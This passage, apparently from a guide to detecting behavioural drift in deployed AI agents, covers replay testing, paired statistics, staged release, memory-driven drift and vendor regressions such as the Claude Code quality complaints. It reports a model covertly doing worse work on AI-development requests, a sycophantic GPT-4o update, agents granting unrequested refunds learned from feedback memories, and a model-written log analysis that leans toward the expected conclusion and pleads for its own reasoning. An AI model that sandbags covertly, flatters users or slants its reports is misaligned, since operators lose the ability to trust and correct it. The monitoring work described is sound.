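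To check the records, the retailer re-sorts the baseline period's actions with the current sorter, in case an update to the sorter or the logging software changed the chart. This is easier if the log records the version of its own format, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises. An outside count is stronger evidence. If the log shows payments rising from 540 to 675 a day, the payment company's figures should show the same rise. Cases with no tool calls in the log also need a closer look. As *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out, the agent may have had good reason to use no tools, or the logger may have missed the calls.

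Splitting the data by type of case, customer group and version can help narrow down the cause of a change. If the agent settles a larger share of every type of case, a change in the mix of cases can't be the whole explanation. A rise only among customers who use a new refund form suggests that the form is the cause. The test software in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) records the model requested for each run, the model the vendor reported, and the memories the agent received, so users can split runs by any of these.

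Splitting by version is most useful when two versions ran side by side, as when a harness update reaches half the servers on Monday and the rest on Thursday. If every case moved to the new version overnight, the split only compares before with after. After a dozen splits, a striking rate in one small group could be due to chance, so it is a lead to investigate rather than a finding.

The CUSUM's estimate of when the shift began can be off by several days, so the retailer lists everything that changed around that date, including instruction edits, harness releases, vendor changelog entries, sales and new memories. Several possible causes usually remain, because companies often release updates together.

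**Change one layer at a time.** The retailer takes 200 stored cases and runs them with September's setup. It then runs them again with one layer brought up to date:

| Setup | Cases settled without approval, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Everything as in September | 120 |
| Current instructions only | 121 |
| Current memory only | 118 |
| Current harness only | 123 |
| Current model only | 150 |
| Everything current | 152 |

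The model accounts for nearly all of the rise here. If the rise had appeared only in the last row, the cause would be a combination of layers, such as an instruction that the new model follows more literally. The retailer would then have to test the layers in pairs.

After a silent update, the old model may no longer exist, but the retailer can still run the current model with September's instructions, memory and harness. If the agent keeps settling about 150 cases, the change probably came from the vendor.

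### Replaying stored cases

The retailer can't reproduce an old case just by running it again, because its records have changed since then. The order system now lists order 55120 as refunded, so an agent that looked it up today would refuse the claim.

Replay avoids this problem by using recorded tool results. The agent receives the customer's original message, and when it requests order 55120, the harness returns the record as it stood on 17 November. When it calls issue_refund, the harness returns the stored result, "Paid", and no money moves. Vispute and Kadam call this mock replay and propose using it to compare two models' conclusions at every step. They planned a trial on 50 past incidents but reported no results.

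Replay can't restore an earlier version of a hosted model. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for agents with five kinds of replay, three of which only read the record. None is guaranteed to reproduce a hosted model's answers exactly, because running the same prompt a month later generates a new answer, which may differ from the recorded one.

Replay fails when the new model looks up something the old one didn't. Suppose the old model looked up the order and paid, while the new one first asks for the courier's delivery record. The old run doesn't contain that record. The retailer could fetch it live, but it may have changed since. Another model could invent a plausible record, but the agent would then be deciding a fictional case. It's better to save everything the agent could look up at the time the case first arrives. This is feasible for a refund agent with a few tools, but a coding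 agent would need a copy of the whole project.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that lets a developer run some steps live and take the rest from the record. It answers the first call to a tool with the first stored result, the second call with the second, and so on. If the agent makes more or fewer calls than before, the replay stops. But the software doesn't detect a change in the sequence of calls, so an agent that looked up two orders in reverse would get the wrong result for each. Matching calls by their arguments as well as the tool's name would prevent this.

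In one of the researchers' six test incidents, a tool based the size of a refund on the order number. The test for this incident replays the model's original request, runs the repaired tool live and checks that a new cap blocks the payment. In all six incidents, the faulty code failed its test and the repaired code passed. This is weak evidence about faults in general, because the researchers wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together and simulated the models.

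They also made 192 small alterations to the repaired tools, and the tests flagged 51. None of the other 141 let the recorded unsafe action through, but the tests could not have caught 110 of them because each recording contains only one input. A retailer that wants to test a payment limit needs stored cases above and below the limit.

### Testing whether the two models differ

The totals of 120 and 150 hide how many individual cases changed:

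| | New model settles | New model passes on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model settles | 114 | 6 | 120 |
| Old model passes on | 36 | 44 | 80 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the 42 cases where the models disagreed. If the new model were no more likely to act alone, a disagreement could go either way with equal probability, and the 42 would split roughly 21 to 21. With $b = 36$ cases switching to autonomous and $c = 6$ switching back,

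$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{30^2}{42} = 21.4$$

This is far above the 5% threshold of 3.8. Treating the runs as two unrelated samples of 200 would give only 10.3, because that method does not account for both models having faced the same easy and hard cases.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends an exact version of the test, which calculates how often 42 tosses of a fair coin would split so unevenly, here about three times in a million. The paper's version tests only for a decline in accuracy, but the retailer should test for changes in both directions because it also wants to know about a fall in autonomy.

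Dropping cases that could not finish the replay can undermine this result, because the new model behaved most differently in those cases. Suppose the retailer began with 220 cases and dropped 20. If the old model had settled all 20 and the new one would have passed them on, including them would make the split 36 to 26 and the statistic only 1.6. The retailer should therefore report how many cases it dropped and read some of them.

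### Running the old model against itself

Some of the 42 switches may be ordinary variation, so the retailer also needs to run the old model twice on the same 200 cases. If 14 cases change between those runs, eight one way and six the other, about 14 of the 42 switches could have happened without a new model.

This comparison can reveal a change that McNemar's test misses. If 21 cases had switched in each direction, the total would have stayed at 120 and the statistic would have been zero. Yet 42 customers would have received different treatment, three times the usual number.

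It also protects against a badly chosen set of cases. Suppose the retailer replays 100 cases that the old agent passed on, and the old model would settle ten of them if it saw them again. A new model that behaves identically would also settle about ten. Because the old agent passed on every case in the set, none can switch the other way, so McNemar's statistic is 10 and looks significant. A second run of the old model would produce about the same ten switches, showing that they come from how the cases were chosen.

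Kübler and colleagues measured this background variation on 25,282 test questions. Rerunning Llama 3.1 8B under identical conditions changed whether its answer was correct on 1.3% of them. Using different software or chips raised that to as much as 2.8%, with almost no effect on overall accuracy. Two compressed versions of the model each changed about 9% of results, but one lost 0.8 points of accuracy and the other lost none, so the number of changed results is a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost.

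All of this requires the old model, so an operator that uses GPT-4.1 has to run its stored cases several times before the model shuts down in January 2027. It should keep the full inputs, tool results, memories and settings as well as the decisions. Default settings can delete these records too soon. For example, Vispute and Kadam's software deletes records after 14 days, or once it holds more than 50, unless someone marks them to keep.

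### How much versions can differ

In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, Jacopin (2026) gave successive Claude models the same Rust programming task, with 28 tests to include in the result. Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 all wrote working code and left out every test. Opus 4.6 kept all 28 in each of ten runs, although it wrote the code in six different ways. Of the smaller Haiku models, which were given a similar task in Python, Haiku 3 kept the tests, Haiku 3.5 removed them and Haiku 4.5 kept them again.

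A company that checked only whether the code worked would have missed the change in Opus. But the study used one programming task and ran each of the three older Opus models only once in Rust. Single runs can mislead. For example, Mistral Medium kept every test in 50 runs of one experiment and none in a single run of a similar one. Whether a model kept the tests also depended on the programming language, and Opus 4.5 kept all 26 in a Python version. Jacopin advises operators to pin model versions and retest at each update. Because these habits are so narrow, operators should retest on their own tasks.

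### Making repeated tests cheaper

A regression test checks, after each change, that a system still does what it did before. Agents are expensive to test this way because each test case needs many runs. *AgentAssay* reduces the number of runs with Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which stops as soon as there is enough evidence to decide.

Suppose the agent should succeed in 90% of runs, and the retailer wants to know whether the rate has dropped to 80%. A running ratio starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, and each failure multiplies it by 0.2/0.1. The agent fails the test if the ratio rises above 18 and passes if it falls below 0.105. These limits keep false alarms to about 5% and missed declines to about 10%. Twenty straight successes are enough to pass, and five straight failures are enough to fail.

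*AgentAssay* needed 22 runs in its experiments, compared with 100 for a fixed design. Every run succeeded, though, so the test always stopped at the same early point. An agent with a success rate between the two levels would need more runs.

The experiments also compared how well changes could be detected from pass-or-fail results and from lists of numbers describing each run's behaviour. Statistical power was 86% with the lists and 0% with pass-or-fail results. The comparison is unfair to pass-or-fail testing because the success rate never fell, so there was no drop to detect. The experiments introduced no faults either, so the 86% measures sensitivity to differences in behaviour, harmful or not.

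Another way to save money is to run fewer tasks. In *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 31,779 records of coding agents at work, from 58 runs of standard test sets. They grouped the tasks by whether the agent had succeeded last time and converted each record into a list of numbers that represents its content. They then chose the tasks whose records were closest to the centre of each group. Running 10% of the tasks reduced token use from 3.44 billion to 345 million, and the median error in the estimated success rate stayed below 5%.

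Much of the accuracy came from the simplest step, grouping tasks by past outcome, which cut the median error by 31 to 51% compared with a purely random choice. Choosing central tasks then reduced the average error by only 3 to 11%, though the worst error was 38 to 46% smaller than with an unlucky draw from the same groups. A small operator could get most of the benefit by sampling separately from past successes and failures.

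Central tasks are typical, so they are good for estimating an overall rate but poor for finding changes in unusual cases. Kübler and colleagues instead selected borderline questions. They ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions, with some randomness, and dropped the 5,604 whose result never varied. The remaining questions contained 86 to 89% of the switches in result caused by compressing the model. A retailer could use borderline cases like these to detect a change, and a random sample to estimate its size in live work.

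### Drift from stored memory

An agent can also pick up a habit from its own records. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer service agent that stores feedback on past cases. In those records, refunds go with good ratings, so the agent starts offering refunds nobody requested. The researchers wrote 40 histories of this kind, set in sales, service, medicine and finance. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated what had earned good feedback in more than 60% of cases, against the interests of the user or the company. The histories were designed to elicit this behavior, so the rate in ordinary use may be much lower.

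*MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents' memories, includes a similar risk. An agent's memory contains cases of full refunds for lost parcels, and the agent applies the same remedy to a customer who signed for a delivery and later found an accessory missing.

To find out whether a note is responsible, the retailer replays the same cases with and without it. Removing a note also shortens the prompt, which might itself affect the decision. The neutral memories that Dabas and colleagues used for comparison get around this, because they matched the suspect ones in length and format. The retailer could do the same with 100 stored claims for late parcels:

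| Notes the agent receives | Full refunds |
|---|---|
| Notes 7 and 15 | 68 |
| No notes | 41 |
| Neutral note in place of 7 | 43 |
| Neutral note in place of 15 | 67 |

Note 7, which the agent wrote during the postal strike, accounts for nearly all of the extra refunds. If both notes had recommended full refunds, replacing either one alone might have changed little, so the retailer should also try replacing them together. *DriftGuard* restarts the agent from a saved state just before it acts, and repeats each comparison to reduce the effect of chance. Each additional note requires another set of runs, so it makes sense to start with notes from shortly before the drift.

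Deleting or correcting the note is more reliable than telling the agent to ignore it. When Dabas and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories, the share of critical settings that changed for the worse fell from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% with neutral memories. An automatic filter removed all the harmful memories in their main test, but in a harder test it also discarded 39% of the useful ones.

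### Choosing a response

Even a clear result from the paired test leaves open whether the new decisions are right. The retailer can read the 36 cases that switched to autonomous. If nearly all of them follow the returns policy, the new model has saved employees some work. If many don't, the retailer has several options:

| Response | Speed | Main cost | How easily reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the change and set a new baseline | Same day | Continuing losses if the judgement is wrong | Easily, but refunds already paid are hard to recover |
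| Restrict permissions | Minutes | More cases for employees | Easily |
| Require approval | Minutes to hours | Employees' time | Easily |
| Return to an earlier version | Minutes, if it is still available | Loss of improvements; new tests | Easily, if the newer version remains available |
| Change vendor | Weeks or months | New software, tests and baseline | Slowly and at high cost |

If the agent may be losing money, the retailer should restrict it even before finding the cause. Lowering the payment limit from $200 to $50 takes minutes and is easy to undo. The new limit will itself reduce activity volume, so someone must record the date of the change.

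Requiring approval keeps the agent useful, but at two minutes each, reviewing 675 payments a day would take more than 22 hours of employees' time. People may also stop reading the requests, as Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests. The retailer could require approval only for the kinds of claim where the agent's decisions changed.

When the retailer knows which layer caused the change, the most direct remedy is to return that layer to an earlier version. The retailer can restore its own instructions at any time if it kept a copy, but it can go back to an old model only while the vendor offers it. Changing vendor makes sense when the problem is likely to recur, for instance because the vendor refuses to give notice of updates. It is a poor response to a single alarm, because another vendor's model will bring many more changes than the update did.

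The retailer should make one change at a time when possible. If it deletes the notes, restores the old harness and switches models on the same afternoon, the chart may return to 60% without anyone learning which change was responsible.

### Staged release

When the retailer controls the timing of a change, it can use a staged release, in which the new version handles a small share of cases while the old one handles the rest. The retailer assigns customers at random, so both versions receive the same mix of cases at the same time. A sale or a lost van of parcels then affects both equally.

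The size of the share determines what the retailer can learn and how much damage a bad version can do. The table assumes 1,000 cases a day and a new version that wrongly pays 10% of its cases. The third column gives the difference in activity volume that a test at the 5% level would detect four times out of five.

| Share given to the new version | Its cases in two weeks | Detectable difference | Wrongly paid refunds |
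|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 700 | 5.3 points | 70 |
| 25% | 3,500 | 2.7 points | 350 |
| 50% | 7,000 | 2.3 points | 700 |

Moving from 5% to 25% halves the smallest difference the test can detect. Moving from 25% to 50% doubles the potential damage but improves the test only slightly, so there is little reason to pause at 50%.

At the end of each stage, the retailer could apply a rule from *AgentAssay*. The new version goes ahead if it passes the tests and they cover enough of its behaviour. It stops if it fails, and a person decides if the result is inconclusive or the tests cover too little. Results will often be inconclusive for rare faults. A fault that affects one case in 1,000 has only about a 50% chance of appearing in 700 cases. The retailer also has to wait 14 days after the stage ends before it can compare reversal rates for the whole stage.

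The two versions need separate memories during the trial. Otherwise the new version could write a note that the old one reads, and the behavior of both would change together.

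## Vendor changes discovered after the fact, 2025 and 2026

Users have often noticed a vendor's mistake before the vendor explained it. The best-documented example is Claude Code in early 2026. On 2 April Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, filed issue 42796 on Anthropic's GitHub issue tracker for the agent. Its title, as given in vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates". Laurenzo posted under a pseudonym, but PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identifies Laurenzo from an earlier LinkedIn post.

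The figures behind the complaint are in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). Ben Vanik, who works with Laurenzo, supplied the logs, and Claude Opus 4.6 analysed them and wrote the text. The logs contain 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from four programming projects between 30 January and 1 April.

| Measure | 30 Jan – 12 Feb | 13 Feb – 7 Mar | 8 – 23 Mar | 24 Mar – 1 Apr |
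|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | – |
| Edits to a file the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | – |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |
| Visible self-corrections, such as "oh wait", per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |

Vanik had also written a script that searched the agent's closing message for phrases such as "good stopping point" and "should I continue". When it found one, the script blocked the agent from stopping and sent it an instruction to continue. The script had never fired before 8 March. Between then and 25 March it fired 173 times, about ten times a day.

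The analysis attributes all of this to shorter reasoning. It estimates that the median length of a reasoning block fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to about 720 later that month. It argues that with less room to plan, the agent edits files without reading them and stops before finishing.

### The missing reasoning text

Claude Code used to save the model's reasoning in its session logs. This text began to disappear from Vanik's logs on 5 March and was gone from every block by 12 March. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that the company had hidden the reasoning without reducing it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that, because the text was missing from stored logs, Cherny thought the analysis had probably misread part of the data.

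Other users found the same gap. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening a log and finding a 600-character signature with no text. The signature is the reasoning, encrypted with a key that only Anthropic has. According to Anthropic's documentation, any reasoning text the API returns is a summary, and customers need an enterprise agreement to get the full reasoning.

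In Vanik's analysis, Claude estimated the length of the hidden reasoning from the length of the signatures, because the lengths of the signature and the text had a correlation of 0.971 in the 7,146 blocks that still had text. The largest fall in those estimates came in February, when every block still had its text, so hiding the text in March can't have caused it.

Cherny's objection is stronger for the later weeks. All the blocks with visible text date from before 12 March, so the later estimates are right only if Anthropic kept producing signatures the same way. The visible text may also have been a summary, and its length might not closely match the length of the reasoning. Vanik asked Anthropic to report the reasoning token count with each response, which would have made the estimate unnecessary.

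Cherny's reply weakens the proposed explanation but not the evidence that the agent was behaving differently, because the counts of reads, edits and interruptions come from other parts of the log.

### Anthropic's account of 23 April

Anthropic's first public explanations were that it had made changes to reduce delays and token use, and that its changelog had listed them. On 23 April it went further. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

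| Change | In effect | What went wrong | What an operator could have measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March – 7 April | Weaker work on hard tasks | Effort setting; output tokens per turn |
| Old reasoning cleared when a user returned after an hour | 26 March – 10 April | A bug cleared it again on every later turn | Share of input tokens read from the cache |
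| Instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 | 16 – 20 April | Worse code | Words between tool calls |

The caching bug has the least obvious symptom. Prefix caching makes follow-up requests in a session cheaper, but the cache expires after an hour of inactivity. The first request after such a break would be expensive anyway, so Anthropic decided to drop the old reasoning from it. Because of the bug, Claude Code kept dropping reasoning from later requests too. The agent kept working but no longer had a record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and picked odd tools. Each deletion also changed the prompt, so the request missed the cache and cost more. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits early. In a log with token counts, the bug would appear as sessions that kept missing the cache long after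 the user had returned.

Operators could have detected the prompt change far more easily from the length of the agent's messages than from the quality of its code. The instruction limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls, which would have been visible within a few sessions. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks without finding a problem. It found one only during its investigation, when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. If that means three percentage points and the agent normally succeeds at 60% of its tasks, an operator comparing separate samples of tasks would need about 4,200 tasks from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

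The prompt change also arrived on the same day as a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. Operators who upgraded that day would probably have blamed the model for any difference. But the instruction also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so operators who stayed on those models could have seen the effect of the instruction alone.

All three changes were in the harness. They affected Claude Code, the office agent Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents. They did not affect the API, so an endpoint probe would have missed them. Willison (2026) wrote that the complaints had real causes but that the models were not among them. If the retailer had built its refund agent on the SDK, the changes could have affected it, but they would not have affected an agent that had its own harness and called the API directly.

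Anthropic began investigating in early March but could not at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its own use of the product nor its tests reproduced the reported problems. The caching bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. Two unrelated experiments helped to hide it from staff, who took more than a week to find the cause. An operator's tests could easily have missed it too, because most tests start a new session and the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour.

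Anthropic has promised to have more of its staff use the public version, to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to release changes gradually when they might make the agent less capable.

### Was the effort change silent?

It is disputed whether the effort change was a silent update, meaning one that the vendor doesn't tell the operator about. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the product. Cherny also told users how to change the setting in a post on X on 6 March, which the company later showed to reporters, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*. Many users still complained that Anthropic had not drawn attention to the change. Anthropic then added start-up notices and an on-screen selector, but most people stayed on medium effort.

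An on-screen notice is enough for a programmer who reads it, but it is much less useful to an operator that starts agents from a script, or to someone like Vanik, whose agents worked for 30 minutes or more at a time in many simultaneous sessions. Nolan reports that, as of mid-April, people on the Pro plan could not change the default in Cowork or the desktop version of Claude, so they could not act on the notice.

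An operator can avoid this dispute by setting the effort level explicitly and recording it with every session. Changes to the default, including the reversal, then have no effect on the agent. The reversal did not simply restore the old settings. Since 7 April the default has been high for most models, and Opus 4.7 has a still higher level, called xhigh.

Anthropic gave no comparable notice of the caching bug because it didn't know about it, and the company's account mentions no such notice for the prompt instruction.

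### Do the dates match?

Most of the fall in files read per edit came too early for any of the three changes. The weekly figures show this more clearly than the averages for longer periods:

| Week starting | Files read per edit | Change by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Effort lowered on 4 March |
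| 9 March | 2.2 | |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Caching bug from 26 March |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

The ratio had dropped from 6.6 to about 3 before March, which is roughly three quarters of the reported fall to 2.0. In the title, Laurenzo blamed updates made in February. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 that month with adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how much to reason about each task. Adaptive thinking would fit both the shorter reasoning and the lower ratio. The release also means that the baseline of 30 January to 12 February probably mixes two models. Splitting the baseline by the model name in each log entry would show whether the ratio fell when the model changed.

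The effort change had no clear effect on the reasoning estimates, which were about 560 characters in the first five days of March and about 600 from 12 March. Perhaps Vanik had chosen an effort level by hand, in which case the new default didn't apply. The estimates may also be wrong after the reasoning text disappeared. But the ratio kept falling after 4 March, from 2.5 to 1.7 in two weeks, and the effort change may have contributed to that decline.

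Interruptions fit Anthropic's dates better. They tripled after 7 March and nearly doubled again from 24 March, close to the start of the caching bug. But they also depend on how closely the user watches. Vanik had been running many agents at once, but lost confidence in them around 8 March and went back to supervising one session at a time. Closer supervision lets a user catch more mistakes, which leads to more interruptions even if the agent hasn't changed.

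The caching bug is a weaker explanation than its timing suggests. The logs cover only a week of the bug, and Anthropic says that a change in how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. If the same change removed the text from Vanik's logs, the bug would not have affected many of the logged sessions. The prompt instruction can't have affected the logs, which end two weeks before it was introduced.

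The three changes also don't easily explain every other complaint. Nolan quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who had two weeks of careless work from Claude Code with the effort set to maximum. The lower default can't have caused that, although the caching bug might have. Some dissatisfaction may come from people getting used to what a model can do and starting to notice its flaws, a rival theory that Axios mentions. That could explain angrier messages from users, but not a change in how often the agent opens a file.

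Outside tests add little. According to *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026), the security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% and 50% for two older Claude models. That is almost no change, and a comparison of models is poor evidence about faults in a harness. The head of TrustedSec, another security company, said its team had measured a 47% drop in code quality. This is much larger than the 3% in Anthropic's test, but the article doesn't explain how the team combined defects, security problems and completion rates into one number.

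### Different work and missing logs

Vanik's work changed during the same weeks. In February, Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a compiler project called IREE. In early March, Vanik moved to five to ten or more sessions across ten projects, including a new system for coordinating agents. By then, 26% of all requests came from subagents, helpers that the main agent starts for tasks such as research.

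Either change could lower the number of reads per edit. An agent that has just written a new file already has its contents and can edit it without opening it, whereas work on an old compiler requires a lot of reading. If a subagent reads a file and passes on a summary, the main agent may appear to edit without reading. The analysis pools its four projects, so the published figures don't show whether the ratio fell within each one. Calculating the ratio for each project would separate changes in the agent from changes in the work. Replaying some of February's tasks would be a stronger test, if Vanik still had copies of the code from that time.

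The baseline is also small. Claude counted 72 edits without a recent read in the first two weeks and put them at 6.2% of all edits, which implies a total of about 1,160. The same calculation gives about 14,900 edits for 8 to 23 March. The week with 21.8 reads per edit contains only three days of logs. Claude had deleted Vanik's January logs, which held much of the earlier work.

The claims about cost are the weakest part of the analysis. At Amazon's prices for the same model, Vanik's use would have cost $345 in February and $42,121 in March, while the number of prompts hardly changed. Vanik attributes some of the increase to the larger number of agents and most of the rest to wasted effort by a worse model. But the report lists 5,608 prompts in February and only 1,498 API requests. Every prompt needs at least one request, so the February count must be missing many requests. This makes the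 80-fold rise in requests and the 122-fold rise in cost unreliable. The busiest day was 7 March, just before the period the report describes as degraded, so heavier use explains that peak better than failing agents do.

The count of stop phrases has a similar problem. Vanik wrote the script because the agent had started to stop early, and added each phrase after an incident. If the script did not exist in February, it could not have recorded any hits then. A longer list will also produce more hits even if the agent stays the same. Searching all the stored messages with the final list and counting hits per turn would give a fair comparison.

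### A model analysing its own logs

Claude Opus 4.6 was the subject and author of the investigation, and the report ends with a plea in the model's name: "Please give me back my ability to think." The counts of reads and edits are easy to check, because a short program can produce them from the tool names, but the interpretation needs more caution.

Some of the report's arithmetic is wrong. It gives 173 stop-phrase hits, but its breakdown by category adds up to 149 and its breakdown by date to 176. It names 5 p.m. as the hour with the shortest reasoning, although its own table has a lower figure for 7 p.m. It also presents small counts as large percentage increases. "Simplest" became 642% more common in Vanik's prompts, but the rates and word counts imply about four uses before 8 March and 19 after.

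The expected answer influenced the analysis of time of day. Many users suspected that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy, so Claude checked whether reasoning was longer outside US working hours. From 8 March, reasoning was 17.7% shorter during those off-peak hours. Claude then argued that the variation between hours had grown from a factor of 2.6 to 8.8, and treated this as evidence of rationing. The highest value, for 1 a.m., is based on 13 blocks of reasoning, and the next highest on 50. Without those two hours, the factor is still 2.6.

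These logs therefore provide no good evidence of rationing. Anthropic denies that it lowered the effort level to save computing power, though it told Nolan that demand had strained its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. Operators can measure the effect of the change without knowing why Anthropic made it.

An operator can still use a model to analyse its logs, but a fixed program should do the counting, and the operator should choose the measures and periods before looking at the results. The operator should also give the figures to a second model or a person without saying which period is supposed to be worse.

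### Two cases from 2025

Anthropic had a similar problem the year before, but in its servers instead of its harness. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which it published in September 2025, describes three bugs that overlapped in August and early September. The first sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer prompts, starting on 5 August. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic made this worse on 29 August, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third sometimes dropped the most likely next token.

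Users noticed the problem before Anthropic, whose tests missed it partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about. The company corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and finished applying the fix everywhere in the middle of the month.

Routing was also "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server was likely to reach it again. Some users therefore had repeated problems while others had none, and an average over all traffic would have hidden this. An endpoint probe could have detected the misrouting if the wrong servers answered it differently, but with 0.8% of requests misrouted, an hourly probe would reach a wrong server only about once every five days. The stray characters were much easier to detect, since a program can count English answers that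 contain Thai or Chinese script.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong. Users posted examples over the weekend, and OpenAI began to restore the old version on Monday 28 April. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that its standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. A few expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the tests it used to approve releases checked for sycophancy.

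User ratings would have been a misleading measure, because people often like being agreed with. That update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which OpenAI thinks may have made the problem worse. A better test is a fixed set of prompts in which the user is wrong. For the refund agent, the retailer could write 50 claims that contradict the order record and count how many the agent pays.

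### Codex and Claude Fable 5

Complaints don't always lead to a single fault. When users reported that OpenAI's coding agent was getting worse, the Codex team investigated and published *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*. It describes cases in which the agent failed to apply an edit, then deleted the file and rewrote it from scratch. This usually gives the right result, but the file is lost if someone interrupts the agent between the two steps. Users also complained that tasks took longer, but the team's monitoring showed no clear slowdown. An operator could detect the first problem by counting how often the agent deletes a file and then creates one with the same name.

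In May 2026 users complained about GPT-5.5 in Codex. According to aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, the head of Codex, Thibault Sottiaux, acknowledged the reports on 15 May and announced the next day that the team had fixed two issues that "could explain" them. An operator that ran the same coding tasks before and after 16 May could have checked whether the fixes affected its own work. OpenAI was the first to report the image bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it announced in September, three days after releasing the models. Operators that reran stored photographs on the corrected models would have seen which decisions the bug had affected.

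Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, had a limit that users were not supposed to notice: it deliberately did worse work on requests concerning the development of advanced AI, such as software for training large models. Its limits on biology and cybersecurity openly passed requests to a weaker model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that people found the hidden limit within hours because Anthropic had described it in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, a safety document. After a day of protest, the company said it would make the limit visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

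Monitoring for drift would not have found this limit, because it was there from the first day and so was part of any baseline. There would have been no refusals to count, and a probe that sends the letter "x" wouldn't have triggered it. Anthropic estimated that the limit affected 0.03% of traffic, but the share could have been far higher for a company that builds training software. Such a company could have compared Fable 5 with an older model on two sets of tasks, one about AI development and one about other programming of similar difficulty. If Fable 5 had done better only on the other programming tasks, the company would have had a reason to read the system card.

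## What this monitoring cannot show

Drift monitoring compares a system with its own past, so it can't reveal a fault older than the baseline, such as Fable 5's hidden limit. If the refund agent's instructions have always misstated the policy on gifts, and the agent wrongly refuses ten people a day, refusals stay at 6% of cases and the charts show no change. Drift is also often harmless, as when a better model settles cases that the old one escalated, or experienced users give an agent longer jobs.

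The operator has to check outcomes to tell good changes from bad ones and to find faults that never change. Complaints and reversals are a biased sample, because customers appeal against refusals but seldom report a refund they didn't deserve. Surveys have a similar bias. A participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. The retailer should instead pick decisions at random. An employee can check them against the current returns policy rather than the agent's instructions, which may contain the mistake.

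A random check is slow to find small problems. If 3% of decisions are normally wrong, the employee has to check about 260 for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. At five minutes each, that takes about 22 hours. Detecting a rise to 4% takes about 2,000 decisions, or 165 hours. An alarm on an activity chart helps because the employee can take more of the sample from the kind of case that changed. Some of the sample should still come from all cases, or the mistakes about gifts would continue.

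### Rare actions

Suppose the refund agent deletes a customer's account once in 100,000 cases. At 1,000 cases a day, that is once every 100 days. The retailer wants a test that detects a doubling of this rate four times out of five and raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time. If $\lambda$ is the number of deletions it would expect at the old rate, the usual normal approximation requires

$$\lambda = (1.645 + 0.842\sqrt{2})^2 \approx 8$$

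where 1.645 comes from the 5% level and 0.842 from the 80% power. Eight deletions take about 800 days. The approximation is poor for such small counts, and an exact calculation gives about 900 days. The retailer would raise the alarm at 15 deletions, when it expected nine at the old rate and 18 at the new one.

| Normal frequency | Days to detect a doubling | Days to detect a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
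| 1 in 1,000 cases | 9 | Less than 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 cases | 90 | 3 |
| 1 in 100,000 cases | 900 | 30 |

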